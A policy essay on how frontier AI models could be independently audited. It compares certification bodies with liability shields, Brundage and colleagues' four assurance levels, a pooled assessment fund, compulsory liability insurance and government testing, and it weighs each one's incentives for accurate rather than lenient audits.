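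Victims would have little chance of recovering money from an IVO. They could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. If an IVO carelessly approved a model that then did $2 billion of damage in a cyberattack without injuring anyone, it would owe nothing. This protection has a practical justification, since few organizations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it makes the rechecks more important, because an IVO would have little to lose except its license. The bill also asks Congress's audit office to report each year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

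### Certificates that protect developers in court

Some states have tried to encourage developers to use independent verification organizations (IVOs) instead of requiring them to. Under a law passed in spring 2026, Connecticut's consumer-protection department can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot program. According to AI Frontiers, a certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

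Gillian Hadfield, who has also criticized companies for assessing their own work, developed an early version of the model, in which governments license private regulators that compete for developers' business and lose their licenses if they don't achieve the required results. Supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than legislators and can update their standards faster. This is a strong argument for private expertise, but competition among verifiers helps the public only if they win more business by being accurate than by being lenient.

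A legal shield makes a false pass more harmful because it reduces L, the developer's own loss from a disaster. In the earlier example, a company loses $2 billion from a delay and $100 billion from a disaster, so it holds a model back when the risk of disaster is above 2%. If a certificate cut its loss from a disaster in half, the company would release models with a risk of up to 4%. A strict certificate might reduce the risk enough to justify the shield, but a lenient one would leave the public with more risk and less compensation.

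### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each audit with one of four levels to show how far outsiders should trust it. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. At level 2, they see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole organization. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

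The labels would help because, without them, two companies could both say they had passed an audit even if one auditor had spent three days sending prompts and the other had read internal records and interviewed staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. But even a level 2 audit couldn't rule out serious deception. The FAA approved the 737 MAX partly because important evidence about MCAS never left Boeing, and a level 2 AI auditor could have the same problem.

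To address developers' worry about secrecy, they suggest that a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors and prospective buyers already see companies' secrets under similar controls. Audit results would also expire when the model or the company changed enough to make them unreliable.

To keep auditors honest, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. That board has repeatedly found careless work and box-ticking, so this type of oversight can expose poor audits without eliminating them.

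Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo or the AI Underwriting Company, which could all gain business if audits became common. But the paper doesn't recommend a way to pay auditors. It lists insurers, a pool run by regulators, an industry levy and business customers as possible sources of funding, and says that evidence on these alternatives is limited.

Customers would want accurate audits of the models they rely on, but each would prefer to let the others pay, especially if the results were public. Credit rating agencies may have switched from charging investors to charging borrowers for a similar reason.

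### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For leading companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to the average audit fee at a large US company.

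An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to show that they were competent and secure, and would move to another company after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated against them would face sanctions.

This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, which paid auditors from a central pool and assigned them at random. It would weaken both catering and shopping, because an assessor would no longer need a particular developer's approval to get its next job. Many assessors once worked for AI companies and may still own shares in them, while others may hope to work for the companies they assess. A fund could also exclude people with these conflicts or assign them to other companies.

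Developers could stop contributing to a voluntary fund, or keep contributing but deny its assessors access to important models. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum help start the fund. This might get it going quickly, but it would give the industry's own body an important role in setting it up. A law could require both contributions and access. Even then, the fund would need to recheck some of the assessors' work, because an assessor with guaranteed pay could save effort by testing badly.

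### Making insurers liable

An article in AI Frontiers favors compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators. The idea has a precedent in Germany. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection companies.

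Boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn from the accidents, but an AI catastrophe might happen only once or never. If an insurer sells a $1 billion policy against one and thinks the yearly chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, the fair annual premium is between $1 million and $20 million. Even at the higher risk, there is about an 82% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, so a decade without one would do little to narrow that range.

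One AI disaster could also produce claims around the world at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen separately. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude any harm caused by AI from their coverage.

The amount a policy covers limits how careful the insurer will be. If a disaster does $5 trillion of damage and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer pays for 0.02% of the damage. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million, so it has little financial reason to demand a safety measure that costs more than that. A government could cover losses above the limit, but this would not make the insurer any more careful about them.

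Insurance should work better for smaller and more frequent harms, such as faulty code or stolen customer data, because insurers can compare their forecasts with actual claims. Koivula and Tlaie point out that insurance also requires strong liability laws. If victims can't sue the developer, the insurer has nothing to pay. A legal shield like the one in California's failed bill would therefore have weakened the incentive that compulsory insurance relies on.

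### Government testers

Government institutes don't need developers' fees, and they have the security clearances to test for dangers such as nuclear weapons. But Brundage and colleagues think agencies will struggle, as the FAA did, to match industry salaries and keep experts. An agency that lacks its own expertise may accept whatever the company tells it. A government can also have motives of its own, such as helping domestic companies or punishing a critic.

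In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that IAPP's *A view from DC* described as a pivot toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least where national security is at stake. Unlike private evaluators, governments can give themselves the power to block a model, as the FRONTIER Act would. But if a government tests models informally, without published rules or results, outsiders can't tell whether it applies the same standard to every company.

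A government could also place evaluators inside AI companies, where they would see decisions that a test of the finished model would miss. But they might come to share the company's outlook, as some FAA managers did when they sided with Boeing against the FAA's own experts. Rotating the evaluators and having someone other than the company decide their pay and promotion would reduce this risk.

A government with few experts could still do a lot by choosing the private evaluators and rechecking some of their work. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year. Rechecking a random fifth of them would mean about five repeat tests annually. An institute the size of Britain's could probably manage that, and developers would not know in advance which models it would recheck.
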